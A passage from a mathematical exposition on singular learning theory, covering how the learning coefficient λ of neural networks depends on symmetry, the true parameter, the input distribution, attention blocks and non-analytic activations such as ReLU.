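| x₁x₂²x₃³ − x₄⁶ | over 7,200 s | 240 charts, 9 s |
| x₁³ − x₂x₃³ and x₂⁴ + x₁²x₄² | over 7,200 s | 1,863 charts, 313 s |

All the examples have three or four variables, about as many as there are weights in a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. In 2011 the binomial algorithm also did not yet carry out the last step, rewriting the result as monomials, which is needed to read off λ. The algorithm would seldom apply to networks anyway, because a network's K is usually a sum of many squares.

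Another program, based on a method by Joseph Lipman, handled the last example in 3 seconds with only 4 charts. Lipman's method works only for surfaces, and it resolves the surface without the space around it. Computing λ also requires the Jacobian of the map on the surrounding parameter space, so the small number of charts does not carry over to that computation.

Faster computers and weighted blow-ups would improve the times in these old tests, but the table shows that running time can range from two seconds to more than two hours for equations with the same number of variables. *An ML approach to resolution of singularities* (2023) treats a resolution as a tree whose size depends heavily on the choice of centres, calls knowledge of its complexity "very limited", and proposes reinforcement learning to search for small trees.

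*Desingularization in Computational Applications and Experiments* (2013) notes that blow-ups spread the data over many charts, which then need to be glued together, in practice by identifying the points they share. Unlike other applications, calculating λ does not require gluing the final charts, because λ is a minimum of ratios and counting the same ratio twice does not change it.

### How symmetry reduces the work

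Many charts of a network's resolution differ only in the labels of the units, so proofs for linear networks can treat just one chart of each kind. For example, this reduces the number of charts to work through for a two-layer linear network whose true function is zero.

K is comparable to ‖AB‖², the sum of the squared entries of the product. Blowing up the set A = 0 gives H² charts, one for each entry of A. Reordering the outputs and the hidden units can move any entry of A to the top left corner without changing K, so one chart is enough. In that chart A = uA′, where the top left entry of A′ is 1. Gaussian elimination, the usual method of subtracting multiples of rows to solve linear equations, then makes K comparable to

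u² · (‖b‖² + ‖A₁B₁‖²).

Here b consists of H new coordinates, A₁ has H − 1 rows and columns, and B₁ has H − 1 rows. The product A₁B₁ is the original problem with one fewer hidden unit and one fewer output.

The next centre is the set where b and A₁ are both zero. If the chart's chosen coordinate comes from b, the chart is finished. If it comes from A₁, elimination shrinks the problem again. After k reductions, the next centre has codimension

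Hk + (H − k)² = H² − Hk + k²,

and K vanishes to second order on it, so the ratio is half this number. These are the same candidates that the dimension count gave, and every chart contributes one or more of them. The smallest is 3H²/8 for even H, and since no chart remains unexamined, this is the exact value.

For H = 2, the procedure creates 24 final charts of only two kinds. For H = 100, it would create more than 10³¹⁵ charts of only 100 kinds. A huge number of charts is therefore no obstacle if they fall into a few kinds that a single argument can cover. Aoyagi's formula for linear networks of any depth also relies on reductions of this sort.

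### What a nonlinearity changes

An activation function between the layers preserves part of this symmetry. Swapping hidden units still doesn't change the network's function, so one chart can often stand for many others. But the elimination step no longer works. It replaces one unit's incoming weights with a combination of several units' weights, which leaves the function unchanged only if σ(b₁x) + cσ(b₂x) = σ((b₁ + cb₂)x). This holds when σ is linear but not when it is tanh, so the blow-up doesn't leave a smaller copy of the same problem.

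A tanh network can have many more kinds of degenerate point to analyse than a linear one. In the linear network, invertible changes of coordinates put B in a form that depends only on its rank, so a 100 by 100 matrix has only 101 cases. In a tanh network with one input and 100 spare units, the cases depend on which incoming weights have the same absolute value. There are 190,569,292 ways to sort the 100 units into groups with equal absolute values, even if no weight is zero and patterns that differ only in how the units are labelled count as one. Each pattern could in principle need its own analysis.

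Aoyagi's results for one input show that a single argument can sometimes cover all these patterns. The matrices in that problem are closely related to the Vandermonde matrix, and they lose rank only in the simple ways already described. With more inputs, the matrix can lose rank even when no two units have similar weights. For example, in a tanh network with two inputs, one output and six spare units, the incoming weights of each unit form a point in the plane, and the relevant Taylor terms are the two monomials of degree 1 and the four of degree 3. The matrix loses rank whenever all six points lie on a curve where some nonzero linear combination of these monomials is zero.

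For tanh with two or more inputs, Kurumadani's formula agrees with Aoyagi's 2013 upper bounds, but neither result shows that the bounds are exact. Kurumadani leaves the rank-degenerate points and networks of more than three layers to future work.

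## How the answer depends on the true parameter and the input distribution

K must be known before its singularities can be resolved. It measures the gap between the model and the true distribution, averaged over the inputs. Changing the true distribution or the input distribution can therefore change the learning coefficient λ while the architecture stays the same, even in a network with two weights.

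### One tanh unit

Take the model y = a·tanh(bx) plus Gaussian noise of unit variance, with inputs spread over the real line. If the true function is zero, K is half the average of a²·tanh²(bx) over the inputs. Near b = 0, tanh(bx) is close to bx, so K is comparable to a²b². This is already a monomial, and the reading rule gives λ = 1/2 with multiplicity 2.

Now suppose the true function is 2·tanh(x). Only two parameters produce it, (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Near either of them, a small change in a alters the function by a multiple of tanh(x), and a small change in b alters it by a multiple of x/cosh²(x). Neither change can cancel the other, so K grows quadratically in every direction and λ = 1. The same argument works for every nonzero true function a·tanh(bx).

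Wider tanh networks follow the same pattern. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) uses Héctor Sussmann's 1992 theorem to list the ways a hidden unit can be redundant. A unit is redundant if its outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight is zero, or its incoming weight and bias are equal or exactly opposite to those of another unit. If no unit is redundant, only finitely many parameters produce the network's function, and they differ by swapping units or flipping signs. The Fisher matrix is also positive definite at these parameters, so λ has the regular value.

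For a network with 100 hidden units, one input, one output and no biases, the learning coefficient λ is 100, half the number of weights, for almost every true function the network can represent. If the true function is zero, λ is at most 5, by Kurumadani's bound. Drawing the true weights at random therefore almost surely gives a λ at least twenty times larger than setting the true function to zero for convenience.

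### True rank and inputs on a line

Deep linear networks allow an exact comparison of learning coefficients for different true parameters. For the earlier network that multiplies two 2 by 2 matrices, A and B, Aoyagi's formula gives the coefficient for each rank of the true product. The last column of the table gives the coefficient when all the inputs lie on one line through the origin.

| Rank of the true product | Inputs across the plane | Inputs on a line |
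|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ = 1.5, m = 1 | λ = 1, m = 2 |
| 1 | λ = 2, m = 2 | λ = 1, m = 1 or 2 |
| 2 | λ = 2, m = 1 | λ = 1, m = 1 |

When the inputs span the plane, a true product of rank 2 is the regular case. The four entries of AB can vary independently, and each adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient. At rank 1, three independent directions add 3/2. One weight remains in each matrix, v and s, and K depends on them only through their product. The resulting term v²s² adds another 1/2 and raises the multiplicity to 2. At rank 0, no direction is regular, and the whole problem is the singular one with the coefficient 1.5 found earlier.

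Ranks 1 and 2 have the same λ but different multiplicities, so their free energies still differ. With a million data points, the penalty at rank 1 is lower than at rank 2 by about log log n, which is 2.6. The penalty at rank 0 is lower than at rank 2 by half of log n, which is 6.9.

If the inputs lie on a line, each is a multiple of a fixed vector v, and the network depends on B only through the vector u = Bv. It therefore behaves like a network with layer widths 2, 2 and 1. When the true function is zero, K is comparable to ‖Au‖². It vanishes if u is zero, which imposes two conditions, or if A maps a nonzero u to zero, which also imposes two. Both give a ratio of 1, and the tie makes the multiplicity 2. If the true function is not zero on the line, the two components of Au are regular directions, so λ is still 1 but the multiplicity is 1. A true product of rank 1 can belong to either case,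 depending on whether it maps the line to zero.

The effect can be large in wider networks. With two 100 by 100 matrices and a true function of zero, λ is 3,750 if the inputs span all 100 dimensions. If they lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, the formula for widths 100, 100 and 10 gives 487.5. To find the exact coefficient for real data, one would first have to establish whether the data lie exactly in such a subspace.

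### What matters about the inputs

Most details of the input distribution have no effect on λ when the true distribution is in the model. By Aoyagi's comparison theorem, if the network's output is a polynomial in the inputs, every continuous, positive density gives the same λ. For example, a uniform density on a square gives the same λ as a continuous, positive density that puts 99.9 percent of the inputs in one corner. The choice of prior doesn't affect λ either, provided that the prior is positive at the true parameters.

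The proof uses the density only to show that a matrix of averages is positive definite. The matrix can also be positive definite for a finite set of inputs. It fails to be only if some nonzero linear combination of the monomials in the network's output is zero at every input. For a linear network with two inputs and no biases, two input vectors are enough if neither is a multiple of the other, but inputs that all lie on one line through the origin are not.

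The tanh unit, whose output is not a polynomial, behaves similarly. If the true function is 2·tanh(x) and every input is x = 1, the data determine only the number a·tanh(b), so λ is 1/2. A second input value restores λ = 1, unless that value is 0 or −1, since neither adds information.

The exact coefficient therefore changes abruptly when the inputs collapse onto a line, but an estimate changes gradually, as it did for δ²x² + x⁴. If the inputs have unit spread along the line and a small spread δ across it, the linear network with true rank 0 has λ = 1.5, but sampled parameters behave as if λ were 1 while nβ is well below 1/δ². For δ = 0.01, this behavior changes near nβ = 10,000, or about 117,000 data points when β = 1/log n.

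### Polynomial networks with special truths

In linear networks, the rank of the true product of weight matrices determines λ. Networks with a nonlinear activation need a different criterion for which true parameters lower λ, and Graziani provides one for activations that raise their input to a power. In these results, d is the number of weights minus the number of independent continuous symmetries, such as rescaling a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights. This is the largest number of independent directions in which changing the weights could change the function.

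Graziani calls a parameter full if the network doesn't degenerate into a smaller architecture there. A full parameter is good if small changes to the weights move the function in all d directions to first order. Suppose the true function is not a limit of functions from degenerate parameters, and some parameter in the interior of the allowed region produces it. If every real parameter that produces it is good, then λ = d/2 and the multiplicity is 1.

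If small changes move the function in only r directions at a full interior parameter, with r below d, then λ is at most (d + r)/4. Each of the r directions contributes 1/2 to λ. In the other d − r directions, the function changes only to second order or higher, so K, which is a square, rises no faster than a fourth power, and each direction contributes at most 1/4. The total is therefore at most r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4. For example, K = x² + y⁴ has d = 2 and r = 1, and its λ of 3/4 equals the bound.

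These two results show two ways the set of functions a network can compute may be singular. At a cusp, changes to the weights can move the function in fewer directions, and λ drops. At a node, the set crosses itself because unrelated weights compute the same function. If each crossing piece is regular in the weights, λ doesn't change. Graziani cites a network with d = 8 and a singular function that comes from three separate families of weights. All three are regular in this sense, so λ is 4, as it is for a typical function of that network.

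Conversely, the functions that Graziani's two-weight network can compute form a straight line with no special point, yet the network's learning coefficient drops when the true function is zero. The singularity comes entirely from how the weights produce the function, so nobody could find it by studying the set of functions alone.

The d/2 theorem applies only if we know all the real parameters that produce the truth. For some architectures, Graziani finds only a few of them and can prove only that λ is at most d/2. This problem doesn't arise in certain families, where every full parameter is good. One such family consists of networks with a single hidden layer, at least as many inputs as hidden units, at least as many hidden units as outputs, and an activation power of 3 or more. For deeper networks, Graziani relies on a theorem that requires the activation power to exceed a bound that depends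 on width and depth. With two hidden layers of 100 units, that bound is about 882 million.

Graziani's statistical model also differs from ordinary regression, because its data are the network's polynomial coefficients plus Gaussian noise. Aoyagi's comparison theorem shows that ordinary input-output data give a comparable K, and hence the same λ, if the inputs have a positive density and the model contains the true distribution.

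### A query-key block in an attention layer

The closest exact result to a component of a language model concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different items in its input. Each item has a vector h of length N. For items i and j, the layer computes a score

h_iᵀ · A · Bᵀ · h_j / √k,

where the query matrix A and the key matrix B each have N rows and k columns. A softmax function exponentiates the scores for item i and divides them by their sum, which gives the probabilities with which i attends to the other items.

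In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) study a transformer whose inputs are graphs. They freeze the encoder that produces the vectors and train only A and B. A teacher with known matrices supplies the correct attention probabilities, so some choice of A and B reproduces them exactly. The scores depend on A and B only through the product C = A·Bᵀ, and the paper shows that K is comparable to the squared distance between C and the teacher's product. This reduces the attention problem to a matrix factorization problem that Aoyagi and Watanabe solved in 2005.

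If the teacher's product has rank r, no larger than k, and N is at least k, then

λ = r(2N − r)/2 + [(N − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋]/2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The multiplicity is 1 if k − r is even and 2 if it is odd. The first term counts the regular directions, which number r(2N − r). The second is the coefficient of a smaller factorization problem with a true function of zero. Setting N = k = 2 gives 1.5, 2 and 2 for ranks 0, 1 and 2, as in the linear network.

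For vectors of length 512 and k = 64, the block has 65,536 weights. Its learning coefficient λ is 15,872 for a teacher of rank 0, 23,424 for rank 32 and 30,720 for rank 64. As in a two-layer linear network, the symmetry group consists of the invertible matrices, here 64 by 64, and has dimension 4,096. Subtracting this dimension from the number of weights and halving the result gives 30,720, which is correct only for rank 64. At lower ranks, the weights have further degeneracies that this calculation does not include. The symmetries of the input graphs do not affect λ, because a finite group of relabellings creates no flat directions.

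The formula requires inputs for which every nonzero change to C alters some attention probabilities to first order. Adding the same constant to all of one item's scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the softmax cancels it. Varadarajan and colleagues write that the condition "must be verified rather than inferred from architecture alone".

Layer normalization, a common design choice, can violate this condition. In its basic form, it shifts each vector so that its entries sum to zero. If the encoder ends with this step, adding the same number to every entry in a row of C does not change any score. The formula then cannot apply as it stands, and one would have to remove the directions that do not affect the scores before counting.

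Varadarajan and colleagues prove their result only for teacher matrices whose unused columns are zero. Other pairs of matrices with the same product can have a higher local coefficient. In the 2 by 2 case with true rank 0, the local coefficient is 1.5 where both matrices are zero, but 2 where one is zero and the other is invertible. Varadarajan and colleagues have not yet compared the formula with sampling estimates, and they say that extending it to a full transformer needs more work.

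### Estimating the truth first

The teacher's rank is known in the attention example, but in practice it would have to be estimated from the data. Lin's analysis of the 132 schizophrenia patients shows the difficulty. The data form a 3 by 3 table of counts, and the model mixes two distributions, in each of which the row and column are independent. λ is 5/2 if the true table of probabilities has rank 1, meaning that the row and column are independent overall, and 7/2 if it has rank 2. BIC would use 9/2 in both cases because the model has nine parameters.

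Lin took the best-fitting table, which has rank 2, as the truth. The singular formula with λ = 7/2 then gives −275.9 for the log marginal likelihood, and BIC gives −280.8. The exact value, computable for this small data set, is −273.2, so the singular formula is clearly better here. But Lin acknowledges that sampling noise would almost surely produce a fitted table of rank 2 even if the true rank were 1. Choosing the wrong rank would change the penalty by log 132, or 4.9, which is as much as the singular formula improved on BIC.

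The procedure is also circular, because computing the learning coefficient requires knowing the true distribution, which the coefficient is supposed to help find. Drton and Plummer's sBIC deals with this by averaging over the possible true distributions, weighted by how well each explains the data. That is practical when the candidates are a few ranks with known coefficients. For a general network, nobody has a list of the candidates or their coefficients.

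### Truths outside the model

Real data probably do not come from any setting of a network's weights. The comparison theorem then does not apply in general, because K, measured from its minimum, also contains a cross term between the change in the network's output and the error that remains at the optimum. This term depends on where the inputs lie, so the shape of their distribution can affect λ.

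The tanh unit provides an exact example. Let the true function be |tanh(x)|, which a·tanh(bx) cannot match on both sides of zero. Let the size of x have the same distribution on both sides, and let π be the probability that x is positive. Averaging the squared error over the sign of x gives, for each size u,

( a·tanh(bu) − (2π − 1)·tanh(u) )² + 4π(1 − π)·tanh²(u).

The last term does not depend on the weights. The first term is the squared error when the true function is (2π − 1)·tanh(x), which is in the model.

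If positive and negative inputs are equally likely (π = 1/2), the best the unit can do is output zero, and λ is 1/2. For any other π strictly between 0 and 1, the best function is a nonzero tanh unit, and λ is 1. The architecture, the true function and the possible inputs are the same in both cases, so the change in λ comes only from the balance between positive and negative inputs.

Again, a difference that is very hard to detect from data can change the exact value of λ. If 50.1 percent of the inputs are positive, the best function is 0.002·tanh(x) and λ is 1, whereas λ is 1/2 when the best function is zero. For inputs of roughly unit size, it would take more than a million data points to distinguish these two functions.

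The theory behind λ can also fail when the true function lies outside the model. A linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs can compute only matrices of rank 1. Suppose the true function multiplies the first input by s₁ and the second by s₂, and the inputs are independent with unit variance. If s₁ > s₂ > 0, the best approximation keeps only the first input, and λ is 3/2.

If s₁ equals s₂, every direction in the plane is equally good, so infinitely many different functions achieve the least loss, and the volume exponent falls to 1. But Watanabe's variance condition requires all the optimal parameters to give the same distribution, as Aoyagi notes, so the usual free energy formula does not cover this case. If s₁ is only slightly larger than s₂, the condition holds, but the difference would have little effect on a network trained on a modest sample.

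For photographs or text, nobody can write down the true distribution or find the network's best approximation to it exactly. K is an average over that distribution, so no polynomial is available to put into an algebra program.

Averaging the loss over the training data instead of the input distribution gives a formula, but generally a different coefficient. Suppose a network with 11 million weights and ten outputs fits 50,000 images exactly under squared error, and its 500,000 output values respond independently to the weights. The training loss then rises quadratically in 500,000 directions and is flat in all the others, so its coefficient is 250,000. This coefficient depends on the size of the data set and would be the same for any other network that met these conditions.

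### Finding the degenerate parameters

Even with K known, someone has to find the parameters at which the local coefficient is smallest. Lin conjectured a relation between the local threshold of a function and its order, the lowest degree in its Taylor series, and inferred that the smallest threshold must occur at a point of highest order. This would have narrowed the search considerably, but it fails for the function

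(x − 1)² · (x² + y² + z²)².

K vanishes to order 4 at the origin, where λ is 3/4, and to order 2 on the plane x = 1, where λ is 1/2. Points where K vanishes to high order are worth checking, but they do not always give the smallest λ.

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, the degenerate parameters are those with redundant units. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that takes a network's exact weights and finds the smallest number of hidden units that can compute the same function, called the rank of the parameter. The algorithm removes redundant units and merges matching ones, in time that grows like h·log h for h hidden units. But the weights of a trained network almost never satisfy the exact equalities that make units redundant, so it is more useful to ask whether a parameter of low rank lies nearby.

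Farrugia-Roberts therefore defines the proximate rank as the lowest rank reachable by changing each weight and bias by at most ε. Suppose two units have equal biases and incoming weights of 1.0 and 1.2, and ε = 0.1. Changing both incoming weights to 1.1 lets the units merge. With many units, the number of possible groupings can be huge. A simple greedy algorithm puts each unit into the first group whose starting unit is within ε. It misses the merger in this example because 1.0 and 1.2 differ by more than ε, but it always gives an upper bound on the proximate rank, in worst-case time proportional to h².

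Deciding whether the proximate rank is at most a given number is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In the proof, each unit's incoming weight and bias become a point in the plane, and merging the units amounts to covering the points with as few squares as possible. Farrugia-Roberts arranges the points so that a small enough cover exists only if a given logical formula can be satisfied.

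This result covers the worst case for one architecture and one distance measure. Farrugia-Roberts warns against overstating it, since the proof uses artificial parameters placed precisely between regions of low rank, and trained networks may be much easier cases. k-means clustering is also NP-complete, yet a simple algorithm often does well on it.

The theorem also does not show that computing λ is NP-hard. A nearby low-rank parameter usually computes a slightly different function, so it need not be a true parameter, and in that case it does not affect the exact coefficient. A sampling run at finite temperature can still reach it, which may make the estimate lower than the exact value at the trained weights.

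## What is lost when the network is not analytic

Hironaka's theorem covers only real analytic functions, so even someone who knows K and its most degenerate parameters may be unable to use it. Many networks are not analytic. ReLU, for example, has a kink at zero, and no Taylor series matches it on both sides. The volume V(ε) is still defined for such a network, so the learning coefficient λ may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that λ exists or provide a way to compute it.

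### Where the theory uses analyticity

K has to be analytic so that a resolution can turn it into monomials. The reading rule then gives λ as a ratio of whole numbers, so λ is always rational in this theory. Graziani states the equivalent fact that the integral of K^(−z), extended to complex z, is infinite only at isolated points, all of them positive rational numbers.

The log-likelihood ratio, log [q(x)/p(x|w)], also has to be analytic in w, so that the theory can control the sampling noise. Suppose that K = u^(2k) in a resolved coordinate u. As Aoyagi explains, the log-likelihood ratio then contains the factor u^k, and its sum over n data points has the form

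n·u^(2k) − √n·u^k·ξ_n(u),

where the random term ξ_n(u) stays bounded as u goes to zero. The signal and the noise both depend on √n·u^k, so the noise fades near the true parameters along with the signal. This is the step that carries λ from the volume law into the free energy of real samples.

In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove that the population loss is analytic if the loss on each example is analytic and the data stay within a closed, bounded set. This restriction on the data ensures that the Taylor series for all inputs converge within a common distance, so one can average them term by term.

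Even with a tanh unit, K can fail to be analytic if the inputs are unbounded. An example is the earlier model a·tanh(bx) with a true function of zero. The Taylor series of tanh(bx) in b converges only for |b| < π/(2|x|), a radius that shrinks to zero as |x| grows. If x has a normal distribution, the averaged series diverges for every b other than zero, so K is not analytic at b = 0. The earlier value of λ = 1/2 still holds, because K remains comparable to a²b². Pixel values and similar data are bounded, so this loss of analyticity seldom matters in practice.

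Lau and colleagues list two further conditions from Watanabe's theory. The parameter space must be defined by finitely many analytic inequalities, and the prior must be a positive smooth function times a nonnegative analytic one. A box with a uniform prior meets both conditions.

### A loss too flat for any positive exponent

The function K = exp(−1/w²), with K = 0 at w = 0, has derivatives of every order, and all of them are zero at w = 0. Its Taylor series there is therefore zero, although K is positive everywhere else. One model with this K predicts √2·exp(−1/(2w²)) with unit noise when the true value is zero.

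K is below ε when |w| < 1/√(log 1/ε), so

V(ε) = 2/√(log 1/ε).

At ε = 10⁻⁴ this length is 0.66, and at ε = 10⁻¹⁶ it is still 0.33. It shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so no positive λ describes it. The free energy penalty is about ½ log log n instead of a multiple of log n. For a million data points the penalty is 1.3, compared with 6.9 for one regular parameter. A sampler would give a small positive estimate, such as 0.035 at nβ = 10⁶, that falls slowly as nβ grows. A single run would not show that the limit is zero.

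Smoothness alone is therefore not enough for the theory. A function can also have a well-defined exponent that no resolution could produce, because resolution gives only rational exponents. For example, the exponent of K = |w|^π is 1/π, which is irrational.

### Which components are analytic

Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so one can check a network component by component.

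| Component | Analytic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, sigmoid | yes | built from exponentials with a nonzero denominator |
| GELU | yes | the input times a normal probability |
| SiLU, also called swish | yes | the input times a sigmoid |
| Softmax | yes | exponentials divided by a positive sum |
| Normalization with a positive constant under the root | yes | the root never reaches zero |
| ReLU | no | kink at zero |
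| Max-pooling | no | kink where two inputs are equal |
| Top-k expert routing | no | jump where two scores are equal |

Muta and Imaizumi classify tanh, sigmoid and GELU as analytic and ReLU as not. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, has the same kink as ReLU because max(a, b) = b + relu(a − b). In top-k routing, a network scores a set of subnetworks called experts and uses only the k with the highest scores. A tiny change in the weights can swap one expert for another and make the output jump.

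The obstacle therefore affects only some modern networks. It affects ResNet18, which uses ReLU and max-pooling. But a transformer built only from GELU or SiLU, softmax attention and normalization with a positive constant is analytic in its weights. Kurumadani's upper bounds for shallow networks cover swish because it is analytic.

Aoyagi proves that softmax outputs are analytic, and also that if the model predicts the softmax probabilities with Gaussian noise, K has the same λ as a function that depends only on the differences between the first score and each of the others. A classifier with ten classes can then be treated as a network with nine outputs.

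Even when a network is analytic, the limiting exponent may not be visible at realistic sample sizes. Consider the function v/√(v² + c), a one-dimensional version of normalization. With c = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, its Taylor series around zero converges only for |v| < 0.0032. At larger scales, the function looks almost like a jump from −1 to 1.

### A ReLU network with exponent 1/3

Let the true function be relu(x), with inputs spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1 and noise of unit variance. The model splits the unit into two halves and moves them apart by a parameter t:

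½·relu(x − t) + ½·relu(x + t).

At t = 0 it reproduces the truth. For other values of t the two kinks sit at t and −t, and the model's error is ½(|t| − |x|) between them and zero elsewhere. Averaging the squared error over the inputs gives |t|³/12. K is half of this:

K = |t|³/24, for |t| at most 1.

K is below ε when |t| < (24ε)^(1/3), so λ = 1/3. The third derivative of K jumps at t = 0, so K is not analytic.

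For a smooth activation σ, the same model's error is close to ½t²·σ″(x), so K grows like t⁴ and λ is 1/4. ReLU gives a higher coefficient because all its curvature is at a single point, where shifting the two halves causes a larger error.

Non-analyticity need not change the exponent, though. Murfet and colleagues give an example in which the model relu(x − b) is fitted to relu(x). When the inputs are uniformly distributed from −N to N, K is proportional to Nb² − (2/3)b³ for positive b and Nb² − (1/3)b³ for negative b. The third derivatives of these two expressions differ at b = 0, so K is not analytic there. But near zero K lies between two positive multiples of b², so λ is 1/2, as in a regular one-parameter model.

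Another way to find these exponents is to cut the parameter space where the formula for K changes. In the example with |t|³/24, K equals t³/24 to the right of zero. This is a monomial with k = 3 and h = 0, so the reading rule gives 1/3. The left side gives the same value.

The learning coefficient λ still exists for ReLU networks of any depth when the inputs are uniform on a box and the true function comes from another ReLU network. Each pattern of active units corresponds to a flat-sided region of input space where the network is linear in x. The corners of these regions are rational functions of the weights, so parameter space divides into finitely many pieces with polynomial boundaries, and K is a rational function on each piece. Resolving K and the boundaries together on each piece gives a rational exponent, and the smallest of these exponents is λ. Such functions are part of a wider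 class, the subanalytic functions, which allows analytic pieces with analytic boundaries. However, resolution already requires too many charts, and here it must be repeated on a very large number of pieces.

One of those pieces can have λ = 0. If a unit's kink lies beyond the largest input, the unit is dead, meaning it outputs zero on all the data. Its weights can then move in any direction without effect. When the true function is zero and all units are dead, K vanishes on a whole region, so V(ε) does not shrink to zero. An analytic K that vanishes on a whole region must be zero everywhere.

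### What happens to the free energy

The exponent 1/3 describes a volume, but the free energy formula also requires control of the sampling noise. The factorization from Watanabe's theory fails here. Dividing the model's error by √K gives a spike with height proportional to 1/√|t| and width 2|t|. As t goes to zero, the spike grows taller and narrower, so it does not approach a fixed function.

The formula may well hold anyway. With a million data points, typical posterior values of |t| are around 0.03, where nK is about 1. About 29,000 inputs then fall between the kinks, enough for the noise to average out in the usual way. A penalty of ⅓ log n is therefore plausible in this example, though Watanabe's theorem doesn't prove it.

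Expert routing is a harder case. Suppose a model uses one expert for inputs above a threshold s and another for inputs below it, the true threshold is zero, and the experts' outputs differ by 1. With the same inputs as before, a misplaced threshold causes an error of 1 on a strip of width |s|, so K = |s|/4 and λ = 1. This parameter contributes twice as much as a regular one, which is impossible in an analytic model that contains the truth. The noise also behaves differently, because at nK = 1 the strip contains about two inputs on average, however large n is.

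### Comparing ReLU with a smooth substitute

Murfet and colleagues acknowledge that it is strictly incorrect to speak of the RLCT of a ReLU network, but they argue from experiments that the problem is probably not fundamental. They estimated coefficients for networks with two inputs and five hidden units, using either ReLU or a very sharp SiLU, x/(1 + e^(−100x)). For true functions that needed three, four and five units, the ReLU estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555, and the SiLU estimates were 0.522, 0.539 and 0.556. The sampled loss also rose almost linearly with the temperature, as the theory predicts.

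This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ReLU and the sharp SiLU are practically the same function at the temperatures they used. In the example with two half-units, this SiLU has an exact coefficient of 1/4, against 1/3 for ReLU. But K for the SiLU model follows |t|³/24 until |t| falls to about 0.015, and it grows like t⁴ only below that. The switch from one to the other happens near nβ = 7 million, or about 130 million data points when β = 1/log n. Murfet and colleagues used 1,000 data points, with nβ around 100.

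Their estimates are also far from the volume exponent. When the truth needs all five units, a direct calculation suggests that λ is 8. After the five rescaling symmetries are removed, 16 of the 21 independent directions remain. Moving the weights in any of them changes the function to first order, so K is comparable to a sum of 16 squares. Murfet and colleagues also calculate that λ would be 8 if K were quadratic across the true parameter set, but they conclude from their estimate of 0.555 that K is not quadratic there.

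The sampled networks probably did not fit the true function. At nβ = 100, a network that outputs only the best constant has nβK of about 7. This penalty is small compared with the volume lost by placing five units precisely, because the prior for each weight had a standard deviation of 50. A network that fits only a constant has one effective parameter and a coefficient of 1/2, which is close to all six estimates. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether kinks change λ.

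The distinction is even less clear with real inputs. If x takes only 256 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, like the brightness of a pixel, no input lies within 0.0039 of zero. In the example with two half-units, K is then exactly zero whenever |t| is below 0.0039, so the exact coefficient is 0. Distinguishing this from 1/3 would require roughly nine billion data points.

### Aoyagi's theorem for one hidden layer

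Aoyagi's 2025 paper extends the exact formula for linear networks to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It first divides the input space into regions according to which units are active. Within a region, every active unit is linear and every inactive one outputs zero. K is the sum of the regions' contributions, each of which resembles the K of a linear network.

A unit is dead if it outputs zero for all inputs and continues to do so when the weights change slightly. It can then be removed along with its incoming and outgoing weights. Aoyagi's example has two nonnegative inputs and two hidden units, relu(x₁ + x₂ − 2) and relu(−x₁ − x₂ − 1), of which the second is never active.

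The theorem divides the remaining units into groups and adds up the coefficients of the corresponding linear networks:

λ = Σ λ_linear(outputs, units in group i, inputs + 1, r_i).

Here r_i is the rank of the true linear map for group i. The bias counts as an extra input that always equals 1. The multiplicity is 1 plus the sum of (m_i − 1) over the groups. In the example, one group with one unit remains, and the linear formula gives 3/2 for widths 1, 1 and 3 with rank 1. The original network has eight weights, so half the parameter count is 4.

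Aoyagi does not discuss what happens when the boundaries of the regions move with the weights. For a single live unit, this movement makes no difference. Moving the unit's kink by s changes the output in proportion to s throughout the active region, which adds a term of order s² to K. The strip that the boundary crosses adds only a term of order |s|³, which is negligible compared with s² when s is small.

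Two live units with the same boundary can cancel each other's effect outside the strip, and then the cubic term matters. The following check is a direct calculation and not a published result. Take two units with free weights and biases, and let them share the task of fitting relu(x) equally. After rescaling, the model is

p₁·relu(x − s₁) + p₂·relu(x − s₂),

with p₁ = p₂ = 1/2 and s₁ = s₂ = 0. To the right of both kinks, the error is a straight line with slope p₁ + p₂ − 1 and intercept −(p₁s₁ + p₂s₂). These two quantities are regular directions and contribute 1/2 each. If both are zero, the units can still move apart as in the example with t, which adds |t|³ and contributes 1/3. The other three of the six directions do not change the function. The local coefficient is therefore 4/3.

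Aoyagi's theorem treats both units as one group with widths 1, 2 and 2 and rank 1, which gives λ = 1. This value is 1/3 too low because it leaves out the contribution from the strip between the kinks. The strip has no volume at the true parameter, so a sum over the regions found there doesn't include it.

The gap grows with the number of units. If 100 live units share one kink with positive weights, 99 independent separations each contribute 1/3, so the local coefficient is 1 + 33 = 34, while the formula still gives 1. Such points are typical of redundancy among live units in a network with one input, because unless a spare unit shares its boundary with another unit, it creates a kink that the true function doesn't have.

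The global coefficient does not change in the two-unit example. The model can also fit relu(x) with one live unit and one dead unit, where λ is 1. No true parameter has a lower λ, because the slope and intercept always impose two independent conditions. The theorem therefore gives the correct global coefficient here, but not the local coefficient at every solution that training might find.

### Bounds for deep ReLU networks

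Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, state that the standard theory does not apply to ReLU and derive a bound without resolving anything. They assume that the data come from a ReLU network that is no deeper than the model and no wider in any of its layers. The average free energy then satisfies

E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU·log n + C,

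where S is the entropy of the true distribution and C is a constant.

As with a single chart, an upper bound requires only part of the parameter space. Nagayasu and Watanabe choose a part where K is at most a constant divided by n. There, the weights and biases needed to represent the true network stay within about 1/√n of suitable values, while the others vary over ranges that do not shrink with n. The volume of this part is proportional to n^(−λ_ReLU), where λ_ReLU is half the number of restricted weights and biases.

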